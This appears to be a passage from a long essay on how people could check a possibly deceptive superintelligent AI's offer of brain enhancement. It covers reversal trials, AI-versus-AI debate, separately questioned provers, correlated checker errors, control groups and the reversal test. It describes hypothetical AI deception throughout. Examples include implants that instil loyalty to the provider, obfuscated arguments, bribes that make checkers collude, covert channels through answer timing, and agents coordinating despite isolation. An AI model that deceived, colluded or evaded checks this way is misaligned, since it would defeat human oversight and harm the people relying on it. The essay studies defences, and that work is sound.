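Engineers can add their own means of cutting an implant's power, and surgeons can remove the device. Either step would confirm that the current has stopped, but not what remains in the brain. To find out, researchers would have to test reversal on volunteers before general release, measuring each person's abilities, opinions and habits before the enhancement and again after its reversal. Some volunteers should have the enhancement reversed after six months and others after two, five and ten years, since Ruge's results suggest that an effect that ends promptly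 after a few months of use may persist after several years of use.

The authorities could then forbid anyone to stay enhanced for longer than the longest period from which volunteers have safely returned. By the rule of three, if 300 volunteers return after five years and none has lasting harm, the risk of lasting harm from five years' use is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. That figure covers only harms that the researchers can detect when they examine the volunteers.

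A working switch can also reveal tampering that an ordinary trial would miss. Researchers can ask the same people how they would vote, once with the implant on and once with it off, so that each person is their own comparison. Suppose the vote-shifting implant moves 4% of them towards the provider and 1% away from it. The researchers would need about 430 people for an 80% chance of detecting the shift, while a trial comparing two separate groups would need 4,400 in each. They would have to vary which setting comes first and leave time between the two questions, because people remember their answers and like to be consistent.

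The provider could defeat this comparison by making the altered loyalty persist after the implant is switched off, so that people favour the provider whether it is on or off. Their answers from before the implant might still reveal a change, but people's politics also change over several years without an implant.

### Reversal against error and deceit

An honest provider will say which effects it cannot undo, let recipients switch the enhancement off themselves and help repair any remaining damage. Reversal then works well against harms that people notice early, such as mania or low mood, but much less well against slow ones. If brain cells have been dying since the third year of treatment, stopping in the fourteenth won't bring them back.

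A deceptive AI of about human ability would find it hard to fake a clean reversal. It would have to make the added ability end on command while the loyalty it had instilled persisted, and no neuroscientist knows how to do that reliably. Some sincere offers would also fail a reversal test, because the best enhancement may be permanent. If 75% of sincere offers and 30% of false ones pass, a pass raises confidence that an offer is sincere from 50% to 71%. An AI like this would probably find it easier to keep control of the switch that turns the enhancement off, or to make life without the enhancement miserable. People can refuse any design that leaves the AI in control of the switch, and they can detect induced misery by comparing volunteers before treatment and after reversal.

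A provider far smarter than its checkers could influence people through changes that reversal isn't meant to undo. While people were enhanced, it could give them excellent advice and draw them into projects they came to love. They would then return to their old level of ability with a new trust in the provider and sincere reasons for it, and a researcher would see only people who had learned something. A successful reversal is therefore almost no evidence that such a provider is sincere. Reversal still offers some protection, because cutting the power or removing the implant stops whatever the provider was still doing through the device. That protection is greatest in the first months, before the provider has had time to change what people would choose after reversal.

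## Can other AI systems do the checking?

Every safeguard so far leaves people to judge the work of a provider that may be far smarter than they are. They could ask a second AI system, as capable as the provider, to judge that work. The second system might predict side effects that no biologist would think of, or notice that turning off an enhancement leaves altered loyalties in place. If it stood to gain when the provider lost, perhaps because people would then buy their enhancements from it, it would have a reason to check carefully.

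Under this plan, people only have to recognise a flaw that the second AI has pointed out, which Paul Christiano expects to be much easier than finding one themselves, as inspection requires. But the second AI must be able to find the flaw, it must report what it finds, and it must be able to convince people that it is right.

### A debate about a gene treatment

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a formal procedure for having AI systems check each other. Two systems receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains from exposing the other's errors.

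Suppose the question is whether a gene treatment that sharpens memory will damage the brain later. The provider says it won't, and its opponent replies that the treatment makes brain cells produce a protein that forms clumps. The provider says that an enzyme in the same cells breaks the clumps up. The opponent says that people over sixty have too little of this enzyme, and the provider denies it. The judge can now decide the debate without understanding the treatment, by having a laboratory measure the enzyme in stored tissue from older people.

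The complete case for or against the treatment might have millions of branches. The judge follows only one, because each debater attacks what it considers the weakest point in the other's argument. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice can't tell whether a professional's move is good but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score. Their proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

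"AI Safety via Debate" proves that if two debaters play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks will reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the same large class of problems that a single prover can settle in an interactive proof. One method is to keep halving the part of a calculation that the debaters disagree about. Suppose the provider simulates a treated brain cell for fifteen years in steps of one minute, nearly eight million of them, and claims that the cell ends up healthy. It must also state the cell's condition at the halfway point. The opponent says which half contains an error, the provider states the condition in the middle of that half, and they repeat the process. After 23 rounds they disagree about a single minute, which the judge can calculate herself.

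Irving and colleagues also tested debate in a simple experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image-recognition program that saw only six pixels of each picture. Two debaters, one arguing for the wrong digit, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The rules helped the honest debater because the liar had to commit to one wrong digit in advance and neither side could fake a pixel.

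Debate needs evidence that the debaters can't fake, because arguing about how a coin landed is pointless if nobody can see the coin. In the example, the stored tissue provides such evidence about the enzyme, but no laboratory has a sample that would show whether an implant will make its users fonder of the provider in ten years.

The debaters must also be about equally strong, or the stronger one may tell lies that the other can't refute. Researchers can arrange this by having a language model debate a copy of itself. A copy of a superintelligent provider would be equally strong, but it would probably have the same goals, and if those goals mattered more to it than winning debates, it would have no reason to expose the original.

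### Questioning two provers separately

Two AI systems can help a checker even when they are on the same side. Police officers who suspect that two people have invented an alibi question them in separate rooms. In 1988, Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson introduced an exact version of this method, a type of proof in which a checker questions two provers that can't communicate once the questions begin. The provers may agree on a story beforehand and can even be copies of each other.

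For example, suppose 100 pairs of a treatment's ingredients are dangerous to take on the same day. The provider claims to have a three-day schedule that keeps every dangerous pair apart. The checker picks one of the pairs at random and asks the first prover on which day each ingredient falls. She then asks the second prover about only one of the two, chosen by a coin toss. She rejects the claim if the first prover names the same day for both ingredients, or if the provers name different days for the ingredient she asked them both about.

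A single prover could pass any one round by naming two different days, whether or not a safe schedule existed. The second prover makes that much harder. It isn't told which pair she is testing, so its answers in each round amount to a fixed schedule. If no safe schedule exists, that schedule must put at least one dangerous pair on the same day, and she has at least a 1 in 100 chance of picking that pair. To pass, the first prover must then name two different days, so it disagrees with the second about at least one of the two ingredients. There is at least a 1 in 2 chance that she asked the second prover about an ingredient on which they disagree. A false claim therefore has at least a 1 in 200 chance of failing each round, and it survives 1,000 rounds less than 1% of the time.

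In this small example the checker could read the whole schedule. But in 1990 László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that a more elaborate version works for proofs far too long to read. Their result is MIP = NEXP. MIP is the class of problems whose answers a checker can verify by questioning several separate provers. NEXP is the class whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer could check in exponential time, which may double each time the problem grows by one unit. NEXP includes everything in PSPACE, the limit with one prover, and most computer scientists believe it includes much more.

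The extra power depends on keeping the provers apart, because two provers that can exchange messages are no better than one. Engineers could put them in separate buildings without a network, but a superintelligence might find a channel that the engineers hadn't considered, such as the timing of its answers. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated a July 2026 case in which AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other communicated and coordinated their actions. Two provers also have the same main limit as one, since they can prove only claims that people have stated exactly.

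### When neither debater can find the flaw

A debater may know that its opponent's argument is wrong and still lose because it cannot find the flaw. Beth Barnes described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain it with prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A quick test shows that the product of two enormous primes is almost certainly not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find the two factors on an ordinary computer.

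Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Its opponent knows that at least one of the ten claims is false, but not which, so it has to guess a range. The dishonest debater divides that range into ten again, and they repeat this until they reach a single number, which usually isn't a factor. The dishonest debater then wins with no more skill than its opponent, since it doesn't know where the factors are either.

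A provider could defend a harmful brain treatment in the same way, by making ten thousand claims about individual proteins, one of which is false. The provider's opponent might have strong reason to suspect the treatment, for example because every similar treatment harmed monkeys, and still be unable to identify the false claim.

The original model of debate had a related weakness, because the honest debater might need an exponential amount of computing to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a reasonable amount, even if the liar uses exponentially more. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. The argument might be far too long to write out for an unfamiliar way of altering the brain.

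The 2025 protocol avoids this cost by giving the two systems different jobs:

1. The prover states a claim, and the estimator says how likely it is to be true.
2. The prover splits the claim into smaller ones that together support it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. The prover picks one whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
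5. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that people can judge directly.

The prover scores points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. In the example with prime numbers, the estimator can assign each of the ten ranges about a 1 in 10 chance of containing the factor. The prover can't make a better estimate, so it can't identify a badly wrong figure and gains almost no points from the lie. The estimator therefore no longer has to find the flaw, only to be suitably unsure about where it is.

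Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any estimator. They also prove that for every dishonest prover there is an estimator that keeps its average score low, using only moderately more computing power than the prover. These results depend on several conditions:

- The argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims make little difference to the main one.
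- An honest prover must know the answers to the smaller claims it relies on.
- Human judgement in the last round counts as the truth.
- The guarantee against a dishonest prover holds on average over many questions, so the protocol can still get a particular question wrong.

The stability requirement seriously restricts arguments about safety. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies favour it, and two thirds do. That argument is fairly stable, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed. But a treatment with ten parts is safe only if all ten are harmless, and a small doubt about each adds up to a large doubt about the treatment. The protocol tends to reject such arguments even when they are true, so it would stop many sincere offers as well as false ones. An honest provider could make the safety argument more stable by building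 in redundancy. For example, an implant with three separate devices to limit its current would be safe if any one of them worked.

The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it requires the true answers in advance, so nobody could run it, and people would have to hope that ordinary training finds an equally good estimator. The mathematics is also new, and the July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier draft.

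### People as judges of AI arguments

Debate still ends with a person's decision, which skilful wording can influence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people debates that language models had written about detective stories with known culprits. In most debates, one side used slanted rhetoric, such as needless jargon, logical fallacies or extra length. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it accused the real culprit.

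None of the four techniques Liu and colleagues tested had a significant effect by itself. They also kept only the debates in which the rhetoric had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so typical rhetoric may have less effect. But an AI that had studied human judges for years might have a much larger one. Suppose judges would otherwise side with the honest debater 80% of the time, and only liars use slanted rhetoric. A shift of 8.6 points reduces that to about 71%. If the offer was as likely to be sincere as false before the debate, a verdict for the provider then justifies 71% confidence that the offer is sincere, instead of 80%.

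People may also defer too much to an AI they expect to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants could consult an older language model whose initial answers were 75% correct. They answered 55% correctly by themselves and 71% after talking to the model, which was still less than if they had always accepted its initial answer. Showing them the model's arguments for both possible answers made them more accurate when its initial answer was wrong, but not overall.

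In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. Someone judging a superintelligence would have far better reasons to expect it to be right. Hiding which debater is the provider might reduce this bias in some debates, but it wouldn't help much here because everyone would know the provider is the one calling its treatment safe.

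### Checkers that make the same mistakes

If human judges are a weak point, people could rely on the agreement of several AI checkers instead. This works best when the checkers make unrelated mistakes. If two checkers each miss 10% of false offers and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of false offers get past both. If the second checker misses half of the false offers that the first misses, 5% get past both. If 95% of sincere offers pass both checkers, a sincere offer is 95 times as likely to pass as a false one in the first case, but only 19 times as likely in the second.

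In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment testing whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a missile-defence system, all from the same specification. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed in a million tests. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the tests, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two tests, eight versions failed. Unusual inputs tended to make several programs fail, even when the students had worked separately.

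Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different basic designs.

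Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers seem plausible to everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for that in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a study of 38 models, and still found shared errors. They scored each pair of models on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement on wrong answers. Pairs whose answers to open-ended questions differed greatly in meaning scored almost the same (0.139) as pairs whose answers were similar (0.141).

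A less obvious difference, in how models produce text, predicted shared errors better. Tieman and Markou estimated this difference roughly by measuring how far a compression program could exploit patterns common to two models' texts. The score for shared errors fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. People may therefore be able to choose checkers whose errors overlap less, but not just by looking for AI systems that express different opinions.

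Counting votes is a poor way to use checkers like these. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but nobody could have told which one from the votes alone. If one of 15 checkers flags an enhancement as dangerous and proposes a test that would prove it, people can run the test instead of relying on the vote.

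All these figures come from exam questions and ordinary software, and nobody has comparable figures for superintelligent checkers. A deceptive provider would also choose its flaws deliberately. If it had copies of the checkers, it could test thousands of harmful designs on them and submit one that they all approved. The authorities can make this harder by keeping some checkers secret.

### A bribe for the checker

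An AI checker may find a flaw and decide not to report it. In his list for MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that if twenty superintelligences with different goals shared a world with humanity, the natural result would be an agreement among the twenty that leaves humanity out. Each party to such an agreement has to know that the others will keep it. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to establish this by reasoning about each other's code, which people can't do reliably.

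In Yudkowsky's example, one AI designs microscopic machines and has a hidden goal of turning the universe into staples. Another AI checks the designs and has a hidden goal of making paperclips. The designer doesn't need to know the checker's goal. It can bind itself to give half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through, provided the checker can verify the commitment is real. A human-level checker couldn't verify it. He also gives a simpler version, in which the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside its design. The new superintelligence would divide the universe between designer and checker, and a superhuman checker could see that by reading the code.

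An enhancement could contain a bribe for the AI system that checks it. Suppose the software in ten million implants would make half the users obey the provider and the other half obey the checker. Human inspectors miss the mechanism, but the checker finds it and certifies the implants as safe to gain control of its half. Yudkowsky concludes that any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent, so people can't make themselves safe by playing AI systems off against each other.

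Game theorists have shown that knowing another party's code can support cooperation in simple cases. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which the players submit programs that can read each other's code. If both submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, neither can gain by switching to another program. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues showed that programs with different code can also cooperate, if each can prove that the other will. These programs are short and receive true copies of each other's code. Predicting what a large neural network will do is much harder, even with a complete copy of it.

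The rules of debate don't remove the incentive to collude. Irving and colleagues let only one debater win because agents that could both win might agree on a consistent set of lies. But the debaters' interests are completely opposed only if they care about nothing except winning. If both want control of the electricity grid, they can agree on which of them will lose the debate and share the grid afterwards.

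### Whether collusion is inevitable

Yudkowsky's argument needs all of the following to be true:

- The checker wants something that the provider could give it.
- Each can verify what the other will do, without people noticing.
- The bargain still binds the provider after it has got what it wanted and no longer needs the checker.
- People can't make the checker a better offer.

A simple calculation shows how the last two interact. Let s be the value to the checker of its share if the plot succeeds, p the chance that the plot succeeds and the provider hands over the share, and r the value to the checker of the reward people would give for exposing the flaw. If the checker gets nothing when the plot fails, it gains by colluding when p × s is greater than r. If the share is worth 50, the checker gains by colluding when p is above 2% for a reward worth 1, or above 20% for a reward worth 10. A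 checker that wanted only to keep its own computers running might value the reward as highly as the share, and would then have no reason to take the risk.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022) that people can prevent AI systems from colluding. A plot to deceive people works only if every system that could expose it stays silent, because a single well-supported report can ruin it. Drexler therefore recommends using many systems that differ in their training, knowledge and tasks, and limiting what they can remember and say to each other so that it is hard for them to trade favours. He adds that people can get very capable help from systems that do limited tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. These systems have no long-term goals of their own,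 so they have little to gain from colluding.

Experience with business cartels gives some support to rewarding the first member to confess. In 1993 the US Department of Justice began to guarantee immunity to the first company that reported a price-fixing cartel before an investigation had started. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. But part of the reason is that cartel members can't be sure of each other's silence, an uncertainty that AI systems wouldn't face if they could verify each other's commitments.

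Adding checkers helps only if they decide independently. If ten checkers each have a 20% chance of reporting a plot and decide independently, the chance that none reports it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If all ten are versions of one model and always make the same decision, that chance is 80%. Nobody has measured how often AI systems from different companies would make the same choice about a bribe this large, but they make some of the same mistakes, which is a reason to doubt that their choices would be independent.

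People could also make the checkers less sure of any bargain with the provider. If people control the computers, neither AI can easily confirm that the code it has seen is the code that will run. People can also send checkers false bribes, which makes accepting any bribe risky. False bribes work less well against Yudkowsky's simpler version, because people can't build a convincing imitation of a superintelligent design with the payment inside it. People must also be able to keep their own promises to reward the checkers. A checker that expects to lose its reward once the provider is gone has little reason to turn down the provider's offer.

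Drexler's case seems stronger for AI systems of roughly human ability, and for specialised ones with no goals beyond their task. Yudkowsky's seems stronger for superintelligences that want as many resources as they can get, since even a small chance of half the universe might outweigh anything people could offer. Neither has evidence from such superintelligences. Yudkowsky's argument does show that a difference in goals is not enough to make a checker safe, because two systems with different goals can still cooperate to take resources and divide them.

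### Trustworthy checkers and merely different ones

A checker that people know to be trustworthy reports whatever it finds, but if they know only that it is a different AI from the provider, it may have any goals and they have to rely on its incentives. This distinction matters least when the provider is honest but mistaken, because it then has no reason to bribe a checker and would welcome one that found its errors. The main risk in that case is that the provider and the checker share a blind spot, so people should choose checkers with different training and let any one of them demand a further test.

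A rival AI system can be a useful check on a deceiver of about human ability, even if nobody trusts the rival. Collusion is risky for both systems because neither can verify the other's secret promises. The rival may also attack sincere offers to win customers. Suppose it approves only 40% of sincere offers and 5% of false ones. Its approval then has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises confidence that an offer is sincere from 50% to 89%. Its disapproval is weak evidence of deception, because it also rejects many sincere offers, unless it provides evidence that people can check. If there is also a 20% chance that the rival would secretly collude with a deceptive provider, false offers pass 24% of the time, and approval raises confidence only to 63%.

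When the provider is far smarter than its checkers, a trustworthy but weaker AI may catch more flaws than people would, but it will also miss the best-hidden ones. A rival as able as the provider could find them, but it might also be able to make a binding deal with the provider. If the chance of a deal were 90%, the rival in the last example would approve 90.5% of false offers and still only 40% of sincere ones, so its approval would lower confidence in the offer from 50% to 31%. People should therefore use an untrusted rival only to raise objections, and never treat its approval as a reason to go ahead. If the rival can prove an objection, that objection protects people whatever the rival's motives are. If the rival colludes, it protects nobody, and it does harm if people relaxed other safeguards because they relied on it.

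A checker that was both trustworthy and as capable as the provider would be a very good safeguard. It could look for altered loyalties as well as physical damage, and explain its findings in ordinary language. But people would first have to establish that it was trustworthy, and a superintelligent checker could pass their tests dishonestly, just as a superintelligent provider could. Unless they could extend their trust to it through a chain of progressively stronger checkers, they would already need another way to tell whether a superintelligent AI is trustworthy. If they had one, they could ask the checker to design the enhancement and turn down the provider's offer.

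## What does a group left unenhanced add?

Even if people cannot be sure of any checker, human or machine, they can still arrange for some people never to take the enhancement. This unenhanced control group could have three uses. Its members could serve as a comparison, so researchers can tell which changes the enhancement caused. They could act as judges, since the provider has not altered their brains. They could also form a reserve, able to carry on and look after everyone else if the enhancement proves harmful.

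Serving as a comparison group, as judges and as a reserve calls for different people. Comparison works best when the unenhanced live as the enhanced do, in the same cities and with the same hospitals. Judges have to know enhanced people well, while a reserve should depend as little as possible on them or on the provider. A country that counts the same 10,000 people towards all three jobs will probably get only one of them done properly.

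### A comparison group chosen by lot

Suppose 12% of enhanced people develop depression within ten years. Nobody can say whether the enhancement is to blame without knowing how many would have become depressed anyway. People who turned the enhancement down make a poor comparison group, because they may be older, poorer or more suspicious than those who accepted. Researchers therefore recruit only people who want the enhancement and randomly choose who gets it. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar even in ways nobody thought to measure.

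How large is enough depends on the size of the harm. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist (80% power). The formula in *Outcome measurements in orthopedic*, which uses it to plan a trial of surgery for broken ankles, gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

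Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm in the two groups and p̄ is their average. For a rise in depression from 10% to 12%, the top of the fraction is about 1.535 and the bottom is 0.02², or 0.0004, so each group needs about 3,800 people. Researchers would expect roughly 460 cases among the enhanced and 380 among the unenhanced, so the finding would depend on a difference of about 80 cases.

Bigger effects can be detected in far smaller trials. According to MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from a Cambridge research unit, 201 people per group are enough to detect a rise from 10% to 20%. A rise from 10% to 11% takes nearly 15,000 per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. Small rises still matter if a whole population takes the treatment. Researchers who check for 100 harms must also expect about five to differ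 between the groups by chance, so they need either a stricter standard, which takes more people, or a second trial.

The control group does not have to go without the enhancement forever. From 1986, health workers in the Gambia introduced the hepatitis B vaccine one area at a time, in random order, over about four years, partly to learn whether it would prevent liver cancer decades later. Even after the vaccine had reached the whole country, researchers could compare children born in the same year who had and hadn't received it. An enhancement could spread the same way over twenty years. But once the last area had adopted it, no unenhanced group would remain to judge its effects or serve as a reserve.

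### Everyone will know who is enhanced

Trials are more reliable with blinding, which means that neither patients nor their assessors know who received the real treatment. Surgeons could give the control group implants that never switch on, but the blinding would not last long, because a patient who suddenly finds quantum physics easy will know that her implant is working.

Trials of psilocybin, a hallucinogenic drug, have the same problem. In *Short-Term and Late-Term Effects of Psilocybin on Symptoms in Major Depression*, the control group took niacin, a vitamin. After eight days, assessors who were not supposed to know which substance each patient had taken guessed correctly for 27 of 34 patients. After a year, 16 of 17 people in the psilocybin group and all 16 who answered in the niacin group guessed correctly which they had received. A 2022 trial for alcohol problems gave its control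 group a sedating antihistamine, a stronger disguise than niacin, but this barely helped. *Evidence versus expectancy* reports that 93.6% of the trial's participants and 92.4% of its therapists still guessed correctly in the first session.

People who know what they received may report different benefits and harms. *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* warns that this knowledge can also change how therapists behave and disappoint those who got the inactive treatment. People left unenhanced might become depressed because they missed out, which would hide a real rise in depression among the enhanced.

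It is less clear whether belief alone can also raise test scores. *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement* describes one experiment in which an hour of memory training raised reasoning scores only in people who expected it to make them cleverer. In another, expectation changed people's judgments of their performance but not their actual performance. *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects* doubts that expectation changes intelligence itself and notes that the few studies are small and inconsistent. In a trial reviewed in *Supporting Visual Working Memory in Healthy Aging*, older adults who took a dummy "enhancer" for two weeks improved on some measures, though later analyses questioned the result.

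These effects are all too small to be mistaken for a doubling of working memory. The loss of blinding most affects outcomes such as mood, trust and satisfaction, which researchers measure mainly by asking people. Those are also the outcomes that would reveal a false offer. Deaths, seizures and brain scans are less vulnerable to this problem. Researchers can also have written answers marked anonymously, although markers may still recognise the enhanced group's answers because they are cleverer.

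### When the provider reaches the control group too

A control group becomes contaminated when its members receive some of the treatment. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* notes that researchers have told these members the treatment might work, which often gives them a motive to seek it. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* found 23 mental health trials that had measured how many controls received the treatment. The median share was 13%, and in a quarter of those trials it was a third or more.

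Contamination makes the two groups more alike. If 13% of controls obtained the enhancement on the black market, their rate of depression would rise from 10% to 10.26%, and the trial would need about 5,100 people in each group instead of 3,800. If 33% did, it would need about 8,800 per group. Researchers may not know how contamination happened. In *Intervention to Increase Condom Use*, 42 of 96 controls recognised pictures from a website meant only for the other group, but the site's access records showed no sign that anyone had shared it.

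The usual remedy is to randomise whole communities. *Set up and assessment of progression criteria for internal pilots* describes the choice for a toothbrushing programme in schools. If each school had both treated and untreated year groups, pupils might talk to each other, but giving every pupil in a school the same treatment meant recruiting more schools. The increase in trial size can be large, because people in one place resemble each other. With m participants per town, a trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many people, where ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between towns. For 500 people per town and a ρ of only 0.01, the trial needs about six times as many people, or 46 towns in each group.

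Putting the enhanced and unenhanced groups in separate towns does not help if the provider also writes the news, designs the medicines or runs the economy in all of them. The provider could then distort the comparison without enhancing any of the controls. Suppose its implant raises the rate of depression from 10% to 12%, and its news service has the same effect on people without the implant. Both groups will have a rate of 12%, so the trial will not detect the harm. The provider could also make the enhanced group look healthier by letting the controls' hospitals decline.

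Records from before the provider existed might show that depression had risen in both groups, but many other things could have caused that. A better check would use two control groups, one living among the enhanced and another with its own newspapers, doctors and employers. If the first did much worse than the second, people would have reason to investigate the provider's influence. They could not be certain that the provider caused the difference, because the groups would differ in their whole way of life. Even with an honest provider, the comparison would be less clear if enhanced doctors found a cure for depression and gave it to everyone.

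### Can unaltered judges recognise an improvement?

Even a perfect comparison with an unenhanced group shows only that enhanced people have changed. Suppose that after ten years most enhanced people want to abolish elections and let the provider choose the government. They may have understood something about government that others have missed, or the implant may have altered their loyalties. Unenhanced judges would still have the old values, since the provider could not have changed them through the implant, but they may not be able to follow the reasons for the new values. They would probably need the enhancement to do so, and would then no longer be independent of the provider.

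Yudkowsky (2004) faced this problem in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, when he proposed an AI that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. He considered letting a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, preview the outcome and answer only yes or no. But he asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. Some Americans of 1800 would have been horrified to learn that the federal government would abolish slavery in every state, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Yudkowsky expected any good future to contain something that would horrify people today. He left open whether such a judge was needed, but did not think it safe to start the AI without some way of checking it.

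Many of the judges of 1800 in his example were wrong about slavery. But the people of 2000 who find them foolish are judging by values that the intervening changes gave them, and a population whose loyalties an implant had altered would look back on its own critics in the same way. The case against slavery, however, did not require superhuman intelligence, and many people in 1800 already accepted it. If the enhanced can persuade unaltered people with arguments that those people can examine at leisure, that is some evidence in favour of the enhancement, though weaker evidence if the provider has helped to write the arguments.

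In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains why it is harder to identify good advisers in morality than in engineering. Someone who knows nothing about cars can still judge a mechanic by whether the car starts. Particle physics is harder to judge directly, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and their working reactors are evidence that it is sound. Nguyen calls a subject a "cognitive island" if it has no test an outsider can use and no link to another subject that has one. He thinks morality is a likely example. People tend to choose moral advisers who share their flaws, so a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably choose a bad adviser and become morally worse.

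On Nguyen's view, a person with fairly sound judgement can still find good moral advisers, but can't rely on them to correct a serious fault in that judgement. Unenhanced judges are in a similar position. They can confirm that an enhanced engineer builds excellent bridges, but they can't infer from this that her new politics are sound, because an engineer with altered loyalties could build the same bridges. They can also watch whether enhanced people keep promises, treat the unenhanced fairly and give advice that turns out well. But a patient provider could make sure that all of this went well until it had what it wanted.

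Suppose the judges approve 60% of real moral improvements and 50% of corrupted values. If confidence that a change is an improvement starts at 50%, their approval would raise it to only 55%, and their rejection would lower it to 44%.

### The reversal test

Judges may also reject a good change simply because it is a change. Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord call this status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), they cite a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with the reliable supply, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with the unreliable supply, 58.3% preferred to keep it and only 5.8% chose the more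 reliable service.

Their test for the bias is to reverse the proposal. Someone who thinks that raising human intelligence would make the world worse should ask whether lowering it would make the world better. If not, that person must believe that intelligence is now at a local optimum, where a small move in either direction does harm. Few points on any long scale are like that, so it would be a surprising coincidence, and Bostrom and Ord ask for a reason to believe it. They consider four:

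- Evolution may have given people the best level of intelligence. They reply that it selected for reproduction in a very different environment, not for good lives in this one.
- Changing over may cost too much. They reply that society would pay the cost once and keep the benefit.
- The change may be risky. They reply that it could also turn out far better than anyone expects, and that cleverer people might prevent other disasters.
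- A much more intelligent person may no longer be the same person. They reply that children change greatly as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them.

A second version of the test begins with a poison that enters the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain. People take a permanent gene therapy that exactly offsets the damage. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before. Hardly anyone would add fresh poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that people should then also welcome the therapy where there was never any poison, since the result is the same.

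A panel of judges could apply the test to its own objections. If its members object that enhanced people get bored too easily or invent more dangerous weapons, they should ask whether they would want people to be less intelligent for the same reasons. The electricity survey suggests that the bias would affect both sides. After ten years, enhanced people would be used to enhancement and might defend it just as stubbornly. The two groups could therefore disagree even without tampering, so their disagreement would be weak evidence of tampering.

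The reversal test cannot detect manipulation, because it concerns whether more intelligence would be good, not what else the provider has put in the treatment. Bostrom and Ord assume that the enhancement is medically safe and that people understand its immediate biological effects fairly well. Both assumptions are in doubt when a provider might be lying. An implant that only raises intelligence and one that also creates loyalty to its provider pass equally easily, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and passing is no evidence of which implant is on offer. Bostrom and Ord add that the test is less decisive for very large changes, the kind a superintelligence would be most likely to offer. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test applies to fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord thought and that its opponents have a reply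 they missed.

A dishonest provider could even use the test against the judges. If they complain that enhanced people trust it too much, it could ask whether people should trust it less than they did before, and accuse the judges of bias if they say no. The judges could rightly answer that trust should follow the evidence, and that an implant that raises or lowers trust without new evidence makes it less accurate.

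### How large and how separate a reserve must be

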